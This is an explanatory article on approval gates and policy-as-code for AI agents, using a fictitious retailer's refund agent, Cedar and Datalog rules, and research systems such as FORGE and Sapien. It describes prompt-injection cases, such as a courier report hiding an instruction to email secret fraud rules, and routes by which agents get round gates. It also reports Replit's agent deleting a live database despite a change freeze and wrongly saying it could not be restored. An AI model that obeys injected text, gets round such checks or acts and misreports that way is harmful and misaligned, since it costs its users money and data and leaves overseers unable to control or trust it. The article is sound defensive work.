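# Policy-as-code and human approval for AI agents: writing the rules, setting the thresholds and testing the review

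## What an approval gate for an AI agent is

An approval gate is a checkpoint between an AI agent and the systems it acts on. The agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling software tools that let it look up records, edit files, send messages or move money. The gate applies a set of rules to each action the agent proposes, then runs the action, refuses it or passes it to a person to decide. Organisations build these gates because a language model's output is hard to predict and because agents read material that outsiders wrote. A web page or a customer's email can contain instructions meant to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

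Suppose an online retailer's AI customer service agent proposes 10,000 refunds a day. The software lets small refunds through immediately, sends some larger ones to a member of staff, and refuses a few outright. The retailer and all its figures are fictitious.

### From a request to a tool call

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The language model inside the agent cannot open the order database or reach the payment system, since all it produces is text. An ordinary program around the model does the rest, and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle between the two. The program sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model returns a structured request that names one of the tools and fills in the inputs. The program runs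 the tool and sends back the result, after which the model either makes another request or writes its final answer. For the kettle, the first request would fetch the order. The second might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "58213", "amount": 42.00 }
}
```

A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, with its arguments. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software, a call also has these two parts, the tool and the arguments (*Tools*, 2026).

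The refund call is a few lines of data until the program runs it, so the order number and amount can be checked before any money moves. Checking earlier would mean relying on the model's plan, which may change with the next piece of information, and once the call has run, the refund has been paid.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses a security argument to place the gate at the same point. The model can affect the outside world only through the program that invokes the tools, so the controls belong at that boundary, outside the agent. Instructions to the model ("never refund more than $1,000") are weaker because a prompt injection or a model error can defeat them. Checks inside each tool are more reliable but become hard to audit once they are spread across dozens of services. AWS sells a gate of this kind and has an interest in the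 conclusion, but the reasoning applies to any such gate.

An approval gate in the customer's program cannot check some tool calls before they run. Web search and code execution, for instance, can run on the model provider's own servers, and according to Anthropic's guide, the work is usually complete before the customer's program receives the response.

### Allow, ask, deny

Policy-as-code means writing the rules on permitted actions in a form that software can evaluate, so that people can version, test and audit them like other code. The policy engine, a program outside the agent, checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs. For the refund agent, the engine allows refunds of up to $100, sends those above $100 and up to $1,000 to a person for approval, and refuses any refund that is above $1,000 or on an order more than 90 days old.

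These outcomes are usually called allow, ask and deny. An "ask" outcome triggers escalation, which means the gate sends the proposed action to a reviewer instead of deciding it by rule. The threshold is the amount, estimated risk or uncertainty at which escalation begins, here $100. The reviewer is the person who approves or rejects the escalated action, although some products now use a second model as an automated reviewer.

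Working products use the same vocabulary. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, an allow rule lets a tool run without manual approval, an ask rule prompts the user to confirm, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The program around the model enforces these rules, whatever the model's instructions contain. When several rules match the same call, Claude Code applies deny first, then ask, then allow. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for another agent product, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. Suppose the retailer writes a broad rule that allows all refunds and a narrower one that asks about those over $100. A $400 refund matches both rules, so it would wait for a person's approval under Claude Code's order but go through without approval under Docker's.

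The gate also has to notify the agent of a refusal. *Kairos* (2026), a design for holding back the effects of an agent's actions until a monitor has checked them, includes such a notice because an agent unaware of a refusal may carry on as if the action had taken place. The refund agent would then tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### Where the idea comes from

In computer security, this kind of checkpoint is called a reference monitor. James Anderson described it in 1972 as a mechanism that checks every access by a program or user to a protected resource. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies his three criteria for a reference monitor to AI agents. Every relevant access must pass through the monitor, the programs it governs must not be able to modify it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

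The first criterion is the hardest to meet with agents. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that three command-line agents checked file paths in one tool but not in another, so a file write that the file tool refused could still be made through the shell, the general-purpose command line. *Kairos* makes the more general point that a monitor at the level of tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. If the refund agent could also run arbitrary commands on a machine that holds the payment system's password, a rule about `issue_refund` would protect very little. A gate therefore needs other safeguards alongside it, typically a sandbox, which is a restricted environment where an agent can act without reaching anything outside.

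The second criterion is easier to meet by design. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. *Agenra* aims to block forbidden calls even if an attacker controls what the agent proposes. It also acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy. For example, the retailer has no rule against refunding an order twice, so two $90 refunds for the same kettle both go through.

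In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends the call, works out the state it would produce, and tests that state against the policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the call and returns an explanation that the agent can use to try another route; otherwise the call runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits this work between a monitor and a policy engine. The monitor holds the action and collects facts about it, such as the tool, the arguments and the user's identity. The policy engine evaluates the rules on those facts and returns a verdict, which the monitor carries out.

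That separation was already routine in software operations before anyone applied it to agents. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, takes structured data from any software that needs a decision, evaluates it against written rules and returns the answer. In its introductory example, a company describes its servers in a data file and has two rules: no server that the internet can reach may use the insecure http protocol, and no server may offer telnet, an old protocol for remote access. When someone sets up the servers, the engine lists any that break a rule, and the compliance team can run the same rules later as an audit. The same arrangement works almost unchanged when the data describes a refund call instead of servers. The engine can also return the "ask" outcome, because its answers aren't limited to yes or no.

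People write a server file in advance, so colleagues have time to read it, but an agent composes its calls while it works. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, trace three difficulties to this. First, the plan is often incomplete when a user grants authority, so the rules have to cover actions that nobody has yet described. Second, information that the agent finds while working may properly influence what it does without giving it permission to do more. A customer's email can supply the order number for a refund, but a line in that email stating that the manager has approved $5,000 does not count as approval. Third, permission can become outdated. If a reviewer approves a refund on Monday and the customer recovers the money through the bank that evening, a payment still in the queue on Tuesday relies on an approval that no longer fits the facts.

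### How common the mechanisms are

The Model Context Protocol recommends human approval for tool calls in general. A person should always be able to refuse a call, and applications should show the user a tool's inputs before making the call. The November 2024 version already included the recommendation about refusal (Model Context Protocol, 2024). In technical standards, "should" marks advice, so a product can follow the protocol without any approval step.

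Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued 21 production agent systems for coding, computer use and business tasks, with data to April 2026. Fifteen had an approval gate (runtime approval), where the agent pauses until a person accepts or rejects an action. Sixteen had scope configuration, where someone sets in advance which tools, files or networks the agent can reach. Fourteen had policy specification, where someone writes rules for the agent.

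The paper's appendix supports lower totals. It names only 13 systems with runtime approval, and its 14 policy entries cover only 11 systems, because three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, another coding tool. Even by these counts, each mechanism appears in more than half the sample. Wang and colleagues worked from public documents such as manuals, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they may have missed controls that companies don't disclose.

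A tick in Wang and colleagues' catalogue can mean different things for different agents. Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks for approval of every terminal command, while OpenAI's Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox and asks only when a command would cross the sandbox's boundary. The policy specification category also includes plain-language instruction files that the model itself has to obey. By Wang and colleagues' coding, 5 of the 14 policy entries depend on the model's compliance in this way. These entries fall outside policy-as-code because no separate program checks that the rules are followed. The survey shows that approval steps and written rules are common in agents, but it did not measure how many harmful actions they stop.

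### Counting what a gate stops

To measure that, someone has to sort the actions into harmful and harmless. For the retailer, a refund is harmful if the customer is not owed it, whether the cause is fraud, a mistake by the model or a prompt injection. The table gives invented figures for one day.

| What happens to the refund | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow: runs without review | 20 | 9,380 | 9,400 |
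| Ask: reviewer approves | 5 | 456 | 461 |
| Ask: reviewer rejects | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Deny: engine refuses | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Total** | **50** | **9,950** | **10,000** |

The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, in this case 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of harmful actions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops. The reviewer stopped 15 of the 20 harmful refunds sent for review, a catch rate of 75% and a miss rate of 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops or escalates. The engine refused 90 of the 9,950 harmless refunds and sent another 480 to the reviewer, so the gate's false alarm rate was 570 in 9,950, or 5.7%. The reviewer rejected 24 of those 480, so the false alarm rate for the reviewer alone was 5%.

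The 75% catch rate covers only the harmful refunds that the reviewer saw. The gate as a whole stopped half of the day's 50 harmful refunds. The other 25 went out because the reviewer approved 5 and 20 were too small to be sent for review.

The low base rate also makes the share of correct decisions, on its own, a poor measure of a reviewer. Of the 500 requests in the queue, 480 were harmless, so a reviewer who approved every one unread would have been right 96% of the time, with a catch rate of zero. The attentive reviewer in the table was right on 471 of the 500, or 94%, so a manager who tracked only this measure would rank that reviewer slightly below the one who read nothing.

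A real retailer would not have the "harmful" column, because nobody has looked at the 9,400 refunds that ran, and a wrongly approved refund looks like any other in the log until someone investigates it. Anyone who builds or inspects a gate therefore has to answer two questions with incomplete information.

One question is where to set the threshold. If the retailer lowered it from $100 to $30, the reviewer would see some of the 20 harmful small refunds, along with perhaps several thousand harmless ones. Reviewing the current 500 requests already takes more than eight hours at a minute each.

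The other is whether the reviewer changes the outcome. In the table, the reviewer stops 15 refunds a day that would have gone out if the gate had approved every escalated request automatically. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests, could reduce that number to five or zero, and the retailer would still have a reviewer, a queue and a complete log of approvals.

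## Sorting actions and writing rules for single tool calls

Before the retailer can write a rule about refunds, it has to list all the agent's tools and rate the actions they make possible. It then assigns allow, ask or deny to each action, writes the rules, tests them, and places the check where the agent cannot bypass it.

### Rating each action

The list should come from the program that runs the tools, since a written description can leave out a tool a developer added recently. For each action, the retailer asks whether staff can undo it, how much harm it could do, whom it would harm, and whether data would leave the company. The table gives invented answers for some of the agent's actions.

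| Action | Can staff undo it? | Possible harm | Who bears it | Does data leave? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up this customer's order | Nothing to undo | Slight | Customer | No | Allow |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel ships | One lost parcel | Customer | No | Allow and notify staff |
| Refund up to $100 | Rarely | Up to $100 | Retailer | No | Allow |
| Refund above $100, up to $1,000 | Rarely | Up to $1,000 | Retailer | No | Ask |
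| Refund above $1,000 | Rarely | No upper limit | Retailer | No | Deny |
| Email an order history to an address not on file | No | A stranger sees one customer's purchases | Customer | Yes | Ask |
| Export the customer list | No | Strangers see everyone's details | All customers | Yes | Deny |

Refunds take up three rows because the same tool can do very different things with different arguments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which uploading code to a team's private repository is routine but uploading it to a public one may be a leak.

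AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guideline for companies building agents on its cloud, sorts actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but an operator receives a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier is in effect an allow rule that also sends a message. It suits the change of address, because an employee who reads the notice in time can restore the old address, but a notice about an exported customer list would come too late.

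Read literally, the guideline would require a person to review all 10,000 refunds a day, since the retailer can rarely get money back once it has paid. AWS itself warns that uniform oversight severely slows routine work. The retailer therefore lets small refunds go through without review because the possible loss is small, even though they are hard to reverse, and accepts that some of the money will go to the wrong people.

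Words like "medium" mean different things to different raters, so it helps to attach examples to the scale. Anthropic, for example, graded harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10.

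### The refund rules in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules that AWS developed. The policy engine in the company's AgentCore service evaluates Cedar rules; AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates its general release to 3 March 2026. The retailer's first two rules look like this:

```cedar
// Rule 1: the customer service agent may issue refunds.
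permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund_agent"
};

// Rule 2: no refund above $1,000 or on an order over 90 days old.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount.greaterThan(decimal("1000.00")) ||
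  context.input.order_age_days > 90
};
```

Each rule starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The round brackets hold its scope: the caller (the principal), the tool (the action) and the gateway the call passes through (the resource). A bare `principal` matches any caller, and a bare `resource` matches any gateway.

The `when` block adds conditions. In Rule 1, `hasTag` checks that the caller's login includes a role, and `getTag` reads it. `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". In Rule 2, `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call. AgentCore converts a JSON number such as 42.00 into Cedar's decimal type, according to AWS, so the rule compares amounts with `greaterThan`. The `>` sign works for whole numbers, such as a number of days.

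AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how the engine combines rules:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches the request, the answer is deny.
2. If no `forbid` rule matches and at least one `permit` rule does, the answer is allow.
3. If no rule matches, the answer is deny.

The order of the rules in the file makes no difference. A $42 refund on a ten-day-old order matches only Rule 1, so it runs. The same refund on a 120-day-old order matches both rules, so the `forbid` blocks it. A call from the warehouse's stock agent, which has a different role, matches neither rule and is denied by default. A `forbid` with no conditions can also turn off a tool entirely. AWS gives an example that disables a refund tool and leaves the other tools running.

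### Which facts a rule can trust

The role in Rule 1 comes from a signed token, a data record that the retailer's login service issues when the agent signs in. The signature lets the gateway detect any change to the record. A prompt injection can make the model write "role: manager" into its arguments, but Rule 1 doesn't read the role from there. AWS makes the same distinction between claims in a token, which the model cannot invent or alter, and tool inputs, which the model writes. The signature proves only where the claim came from, so if the retailer gives its refund agent an administrator's role by mistake, the token will carry that role with a valid signature.

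The model also writes the refund amount, but Rule 2 can safely test it because the payment system pays that same amount. If the model writes $50 for a $5,000 refund, the customer receives $50.

The age of the order is different because the payment itself doesn't depend on it. AWS's version of the 90-day rule reads the order date from the tool's input. If the model supplies that date, a mistake or an injected instruction can make a 200-day-old order look recent, and the rule will let it through. The retailer needs a trusted program to look up the order and write its age into the request, replacing anything the model put there. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that such a program can run in AgentCore as an "interceptor", which can add information to a request before the engine evaluates the Cedar rules.

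### Building "ask" from allow and deny

Rules 1 and 2 would let a $400 refund through without anyone seeing it. That refund should wait for a person, but Cedar returns only allow or deny. The retailer can build the third outcome by refusing the refund until the record shows an approval:

```cedar
// Rule 3: above $100, only with a recorded approval.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
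  resource
)
when { context.input.amount.greaterThan(decimal("100.00")) }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___request_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

Plain Cedar looks at one request at a time, as InfoQ (2026) explains, so it cannot see whether anyone approved the refund earlier. The `temporal` block belongs to Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar that can also test what happened earlier in a session. Rule 3 adapts an example about selling shares from AWS's *Temporal policies*. For the $400 refund, the steps are as follows:

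1. The agent calls `issue_refund`. Rule 3 matches, and the engine refuses the call.
2. The agent calls `request_approval` with the order number and the amount. This tool puts the case in a reviewer's queue and returns the reviewer's answer.
3. The engine records that answer in the session's history.
4. The agent calls `issue_refund` again. If the history holds an approval from the past hour for the same order and amount, Rule 3 no longer applies and Rule 1 permits the refund.

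The retailer also needs a `permit` rule for `request_approval`. Without one, the engine would refuse the request by default and record it as an error, and Rule 3 would never count that error as an approval.

The lines inside the `temporal` block tie each approval to an order number and amount. Without them, an approval for a $120 refund would also release one for $900. The rule checks the approval tool's `output` because the model can write the input. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of a private bank's agent that needs approval for trades over $25,000. The bank's rule looks for the word "approved" in the input, which is safe only if something else prevents the agent from calling the approval tool and filling in the word itself. The bank's rule also limits each approval to a single trade. Rule 3 has no such limit, so the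 agent could repeat an approved refund within the hour unless another rule about history prevents it.

The bank example also shows why Rule 3 is a `forbid`. AWS writes most of the bank's requirements as separate `permit` rules for the same trading tool, such as one for a recent market price and another for approval of large trades. Cedar needs only one matching `permit`, so if the bank loaded the rules as printed, a $30,000 trade with a fresh price and no approval would match the price rule and go ahead. A requirement that must always hold therefore belongs in a `forbid` with an `unless` clause, because no `permit` added later can override it. The `unless` clause only lifts the prohibition, so the refund still needs Rule 1 to permit it.

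Developers can also build the third outcome in other ways. An interceptor could look up the approval in the retailer's own records and add it to the request for a plain Cedar rule to test. Keycard's *Control Tool Calls*, a guide to another Cedar-based product, describes attaching a label to a `permit` rule. When that rule matches, the program around the engine shows a person the exact command and a description from the policy, then waits for approval.

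### An engine with three outcomes

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents. Its decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. On PROMPT, the program asks the application or its user to confirm the call.

The function runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that gives a decision. It first denies calls that break built-in safety limits and, in read-only mode, any tool that could change something. It then applies the deny rules for the current run, the host application's own rules and the rules of the chosen permission mode, in that order. If none of these matches, it returns PROMPT for tools flagged as requiring confirmation and ALLOW for all others.

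That last step makes Agentao's default the opposite of Cedar's. If a developer gives the refund agent a new tool that issues store credit and nobody writes a rule for it, Cedar refuses every call to the tool until someone does. Agentao's function lets the calls run unless the tool has the confirmation flag or an earlier check stops them. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative because malformed calls and unknown tools fail, but a registered tool counts as known even if no rule covers it. A team that uses this design can close the gap by adding a final rule that returns PROMPT for any call the earlier rules missed.

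The host applies the first of its rules that matches, so a broad allow rule overrides a narrower prompt rule that comes after it, as it does under Docker's order. A Cedar `forbid` applies wherever it appears in the file.

### Testing the rules

The simplest test is a list of requests with the answer each should get. For the retailer, a $100.00 refund should run and a $100.01 refund should wait for approval. With an approval on record, a $1,000.00 refund should go through and a $1,000.01 refund should still fail. A 90-day-old order should qualify for a refund, and a 91-day-old order should not. The list should also include a request from a caller with no role.

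Boundary values need particular care. AWS's introductory Cedar example requires refunds to be "$500 or less", but its code tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would wrongly fail.

Automated analysis can find errors that a short list of test cases misses. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests, so software can translate each rule into a logical formula and check whether any possible request satisfies it.

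One rule was meant to allow refunds for gold or platinum customers, but it used "and" instead of "or". No customer is in both tiers, so the rule never allows a refund. A rule for bulk discounts has the opposite problem. It allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100, if the quantity is below 100, or if the customer is platinum. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so the rule allows every discount.

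Rules that look reasonable on their own can also conflict. In another of AWS's examples, a `permit` allows gold customers refunds below $100, while a `forbid` blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Every refund below $100 is also below $500, so the `forbid` completely overrides the `permit`.

Edits are harder to judge by eye. AWS starts with a rule that allows bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order contains limited-edition products and has more than 200 items. An extra condition looks stricter, but here it narrows the exception and widens the permission. To compare the versions, the software searches for a request that the new rules allow and the old ones refuse:

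- **Old rule:** quantity ≥ 50, and no limited-edition products.
- **New rule:** quantity ≥ 50, and either no limited-edition products or quantity ≤ 200.
- **Newly allowed:** limited-edition orders with 50 ≤ quantity ≤ 200.

An order for 73 limited-edition items falls in that range. The analysis labels the edited rules "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, so a colleague has a specific result to approve or question.

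This kind of analysis cannot show whether a rule matches what its author wanted. If the retailer typed $10,000 instead of $1,000 in Rule 2, the rule would still be consistent. Comparing it with the previous version would reveal the change, but only if that version existed and was correct. The same limit applies when AgentCore uses a language model to draft rules from plain English. The software checks that the draft refers to real tools and arguments and looks for impossible or overly broad conditions, but someone who knows the refund policy still has to read the draft.

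Teams can also turn the analysis off. According to AWS, any finding blocks a new rule in AgentCore's strict setting, while the looser setting runs only the checks against the tools' definitions. A rule that passes can then run in log-only mode, where AWS says the engine records the rule's matches in live traffic without letting them affect any decision. Before enforcing a new refund limit, the retailer could see how many refunds it would stop. Log-only mode is for new rules, because switching an existing rule to it suspends that rule's protection.

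### Allow rules that grow too broad

A sound set of rules can weaken once people start using it, because each approval prompt interrupts their work and they can stop the interruptions by adding an allow rule. Claude Code users can write such rules for Bash, the program the agent uses to run commands on their computer. A rule that allows only the project's test command is narrow. The rule `Bash(python:*)` is much broader than it looks, because it allows any command that starts Python, and a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

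Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one Bash allow rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which amount to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a Bash rule wrote a very broad one. If they are only of those who wrote rules, about 24% of active users had broad rules.

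Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash prompt, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The company published these numbers to support replacing manual prompts with an automated reviewer, and they describe the settings people used, not whether any damage resulted. A developer who works in a disposable sandbox may lose little through a broad rule. But a team that relies on prompts to catch dangerous commands should check how many of its users still see them.

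In auto mode, where the automated reviewer checks commands, Claude Code ignores broad allow rules that would let arbitrary code run. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules block actions in every mode, including the bypass mode, and ask rules still force a prompt in auto mode. But a deny rule on `rm`, the command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same files.

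The retailer's rules resist this kind of drift fairly well. Suppose a manager responds to complaints about refused refunds by adding a `permit` for every caller and every amount. Rules 2 and 3 would still block refunds above $1,000 and require approval above $100. But the stock agent could now issue small refunds, because only the missing `permit` had prevented it.

### Placing the check where the agent cannot avoid it

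As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes, the engine evaluates the calls that pass through the gateway, so the retailer has to block calls that take any other route. It should keep the payment system's password out of the agent's runtime environment and make the payment system accept refunds only through the gateway. AgentCore can also hide any tool that the rules would always refuse by leaving it out of the list of tools that the gateway gives the agent.

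An AI agent can violate a restriction that exists only as an instruction to the model. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

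SaaStr reports that the agent that deleted the data had direct access to the production database, which held live data, while it was working on the app's development. Lemkin's team had assumed that the test version of the app used a separate database, but both versions shared one. The team warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system could enforce the warnings. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". Neither account lists the agent's exact database privileges.

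Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him a restore would not work. Replit then began separating development databases from production ones and announced a planning-only mode where the agent could discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze, since a user could still leave it and let the agent edit code. The database separation doesn't depend on the user choosing the right mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses its own production database. A mistaken delete command sent over the agent's default connection would therefore erase test data.

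## Writing rules that depend on history, task or meaning

Except for Rule 3, which checks for an earlier approval, the retailer's rules check only the contents of each call. Some leaks get past such rules because each step is acceptable by itself. Suppose a courier sends a damage report about the broken kettle, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in it to email the retailer's fraud-screening rules to an outside address. The agent reads the report, opens the internal file and sends the email. It reads couriers' reports, consults the fraud rules and emails outsiders every day, so a rule against any one of those actions would stop ordinary work.

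*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) concludes that a violation like this one is a property of a sequence of actions. In its framework, a policy takes in the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. An ordinary access rule is the special case that ignores the steps so far. The paper contains no experiments, but several research teams have built and tested systems that enforce rules about sequences.

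### Tracing what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a system that records each session as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, linked to any later event that may depend on it. In the courier case, the three events that matter are the courier's report, the contents of the fraud file, and the proposed email, which depends on both.

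The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In the version below, adapted to the retailer, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```datalog
% Outside text taints whatever depends on it.
tainted(X) :- from_outside(X).
tainted(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), tainted(Y).

% Secrets carry over in the same way.
has_secret(X) :- sensitive_file(X).
has_secret(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), has_secret(Y).

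% No external email that is both tainted and secret.
deny(A) :- external_email(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

The courier's report is tainted because it came from outside. The next line passes the taint to any event that depends on a tainted one. That line refers to itself, so the taint spreads along chains of any length and would reach the email even if the agent had first summarised the report and handed the summary to another agent. The fraud file's secret mark spreads in the same way. The email carries both marks and goes to an outside address, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow a reply to the courier sent before the agent had opened the fraud file.

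The marks show only possible influence. FORGE links each of the model's messages to all the history the model received, so every external email after those two readings carries both marks, even one that confirms a collection time. Conversely, if a link is missing, the rules are applied to an incomplete history. Someone also has to tell the system which files are sensitive and which sources are external.

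The same language can express the retailer's approval requirement in one line:

```datalog
deny(A) :- refund_over_100(A), not has_approval(A).
```

The hard part is defining `has_approval`. One of FORGE's test policies, for an airline, accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the messages that led to the action, even if it concerns a different reservation. A "yes" about one booking could therefore allow a change to another. Rule 3 prevents this problem for refunds.

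Another test applied a stricter rule: agents researching drug side effects needed new approval in each session before querying a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly. But the refusal message included an instruction to keep calling the approval tool until it succeeded, which would fill a human reviewer's queue with repeated requests.

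### What FORGE stopped and what it cost

A small experiment tested an email leak much like the courier's. An agent with only a written instruction against leaking data sent a top-secret file to the attacker in all five trials. Under the taint rules, it never sent the file and still completed a legitimate email task every time. Five trials of a single attack show that the mechanism works but are too few to give a reliable success rate.

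AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, gives a better estimate. Its attacks hide instructions in tool results. The researchers compared two FORGE policies using an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each setup. The strict policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The finer one, called a provenance policy, checks whether the user asked for that kind of action and where each argument came from. It would allow an email to an address the user typed, even after the agent had read an outside document, but block an email to an address that first appeared in that document.

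Every setup in the table also repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Setup | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Mean time per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| With a list of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
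| With FORGE, strict policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| With FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The 0.9% figure overstates the damage because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked their calls. Under the provenance policy, 10 of 4,745 attacks took effect. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final reply, which never reaches the monitor because it involves no tool call.

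With this defence, the agent failed to finish about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A much simpler defence, in which a model picks a list of allowed tools from the user's request, stopped fewer attacks but let the agent finish more tasks. The better choice depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. The retailer might accept the tool list if an attacker could gain only a $100 refund, but the risk of a leaked customer list would justify the first defence's extra refusals.

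The provenance policy raised the mean running time by 30% but the median by only about 6%, so a minority of slow runs accounts for much of the increase. Some of the delay comes from extra model calls after a refusal. In a separate test with 32 agents running at once, the check itself took a median of less than a millisecond per decision.

### Writing a policy for each task

The retailer can write its rules in advance because its agent does one kind of work, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed job. Whether it should transfer money, for example, depends on whether the user asked it to repay a friend or to summarize the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model doesn't see the emails and web pages that the agent will read later, so instructions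 hidden there cannot influence the initial policy.

Suppose an employee tells the retailer's agent to refund the kettle that a customer named Ito reported broken. A policy in Sapien's notation might look like this:

```text
find_reports(customer="Ito")@found
  . issue_refund(order_id=PREDICATE(is_reported_kettle),
                 amount=PREDICATE(is_price_paid))
```

The dot means "then". `@found` stores the result of the search, and each `PREDICATE` is a short Python function that can check an argument against the stored result.

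Sapien converts the policy into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. At the start, the agent can only search. After the search, it can issue one refund, for the reported order and the price paid. The policy permits nothing after that, so a second payment for the same kettle fails. A second search would also fail, even if the first had found nothing. Tiffany and colleagues observed failures of this kind, which occur because the model that writes the policy has to predict what the data will look like. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

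When a request leaves details open, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the rest of the policy. A policy can also rely on another model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. If an attacker tricks that model into answering yes, the limits on tools, recipients and order of steps still apply.

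Sapien's security figures come from an analysis of the policies rather than from live attacks. Tiffany and colleagues assumed a "fully hijacked" agent, meaning the attacker can make it propose any tool call. They also assumed that the attacker can fool every yes-or-no check, and that a gap filled from attacker-controlled text permits everything. They then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Automated checks settled most cases by testing whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed, whether it allowed a known attack sequence, and whether another model could find a sequence that worked. The researchers judged the rest by hand.

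On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them, while lists of allowed tools ruled out 83 to 87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where Sapien's policies ruled out 62 to 85% and the tool lists 22 to 35%. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks to misuse tools that the task requires. Three of the four models were tested on only 40 of these attacks each, and the one tested on all 212 reached 65%. These percentages are not comparable with FORGE's results, because the model in FORGE's test could ignore the injected instruction, whereas here it always obeys.

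Agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. The main drawback was the added time. On Toolathlon, writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, and a whole task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

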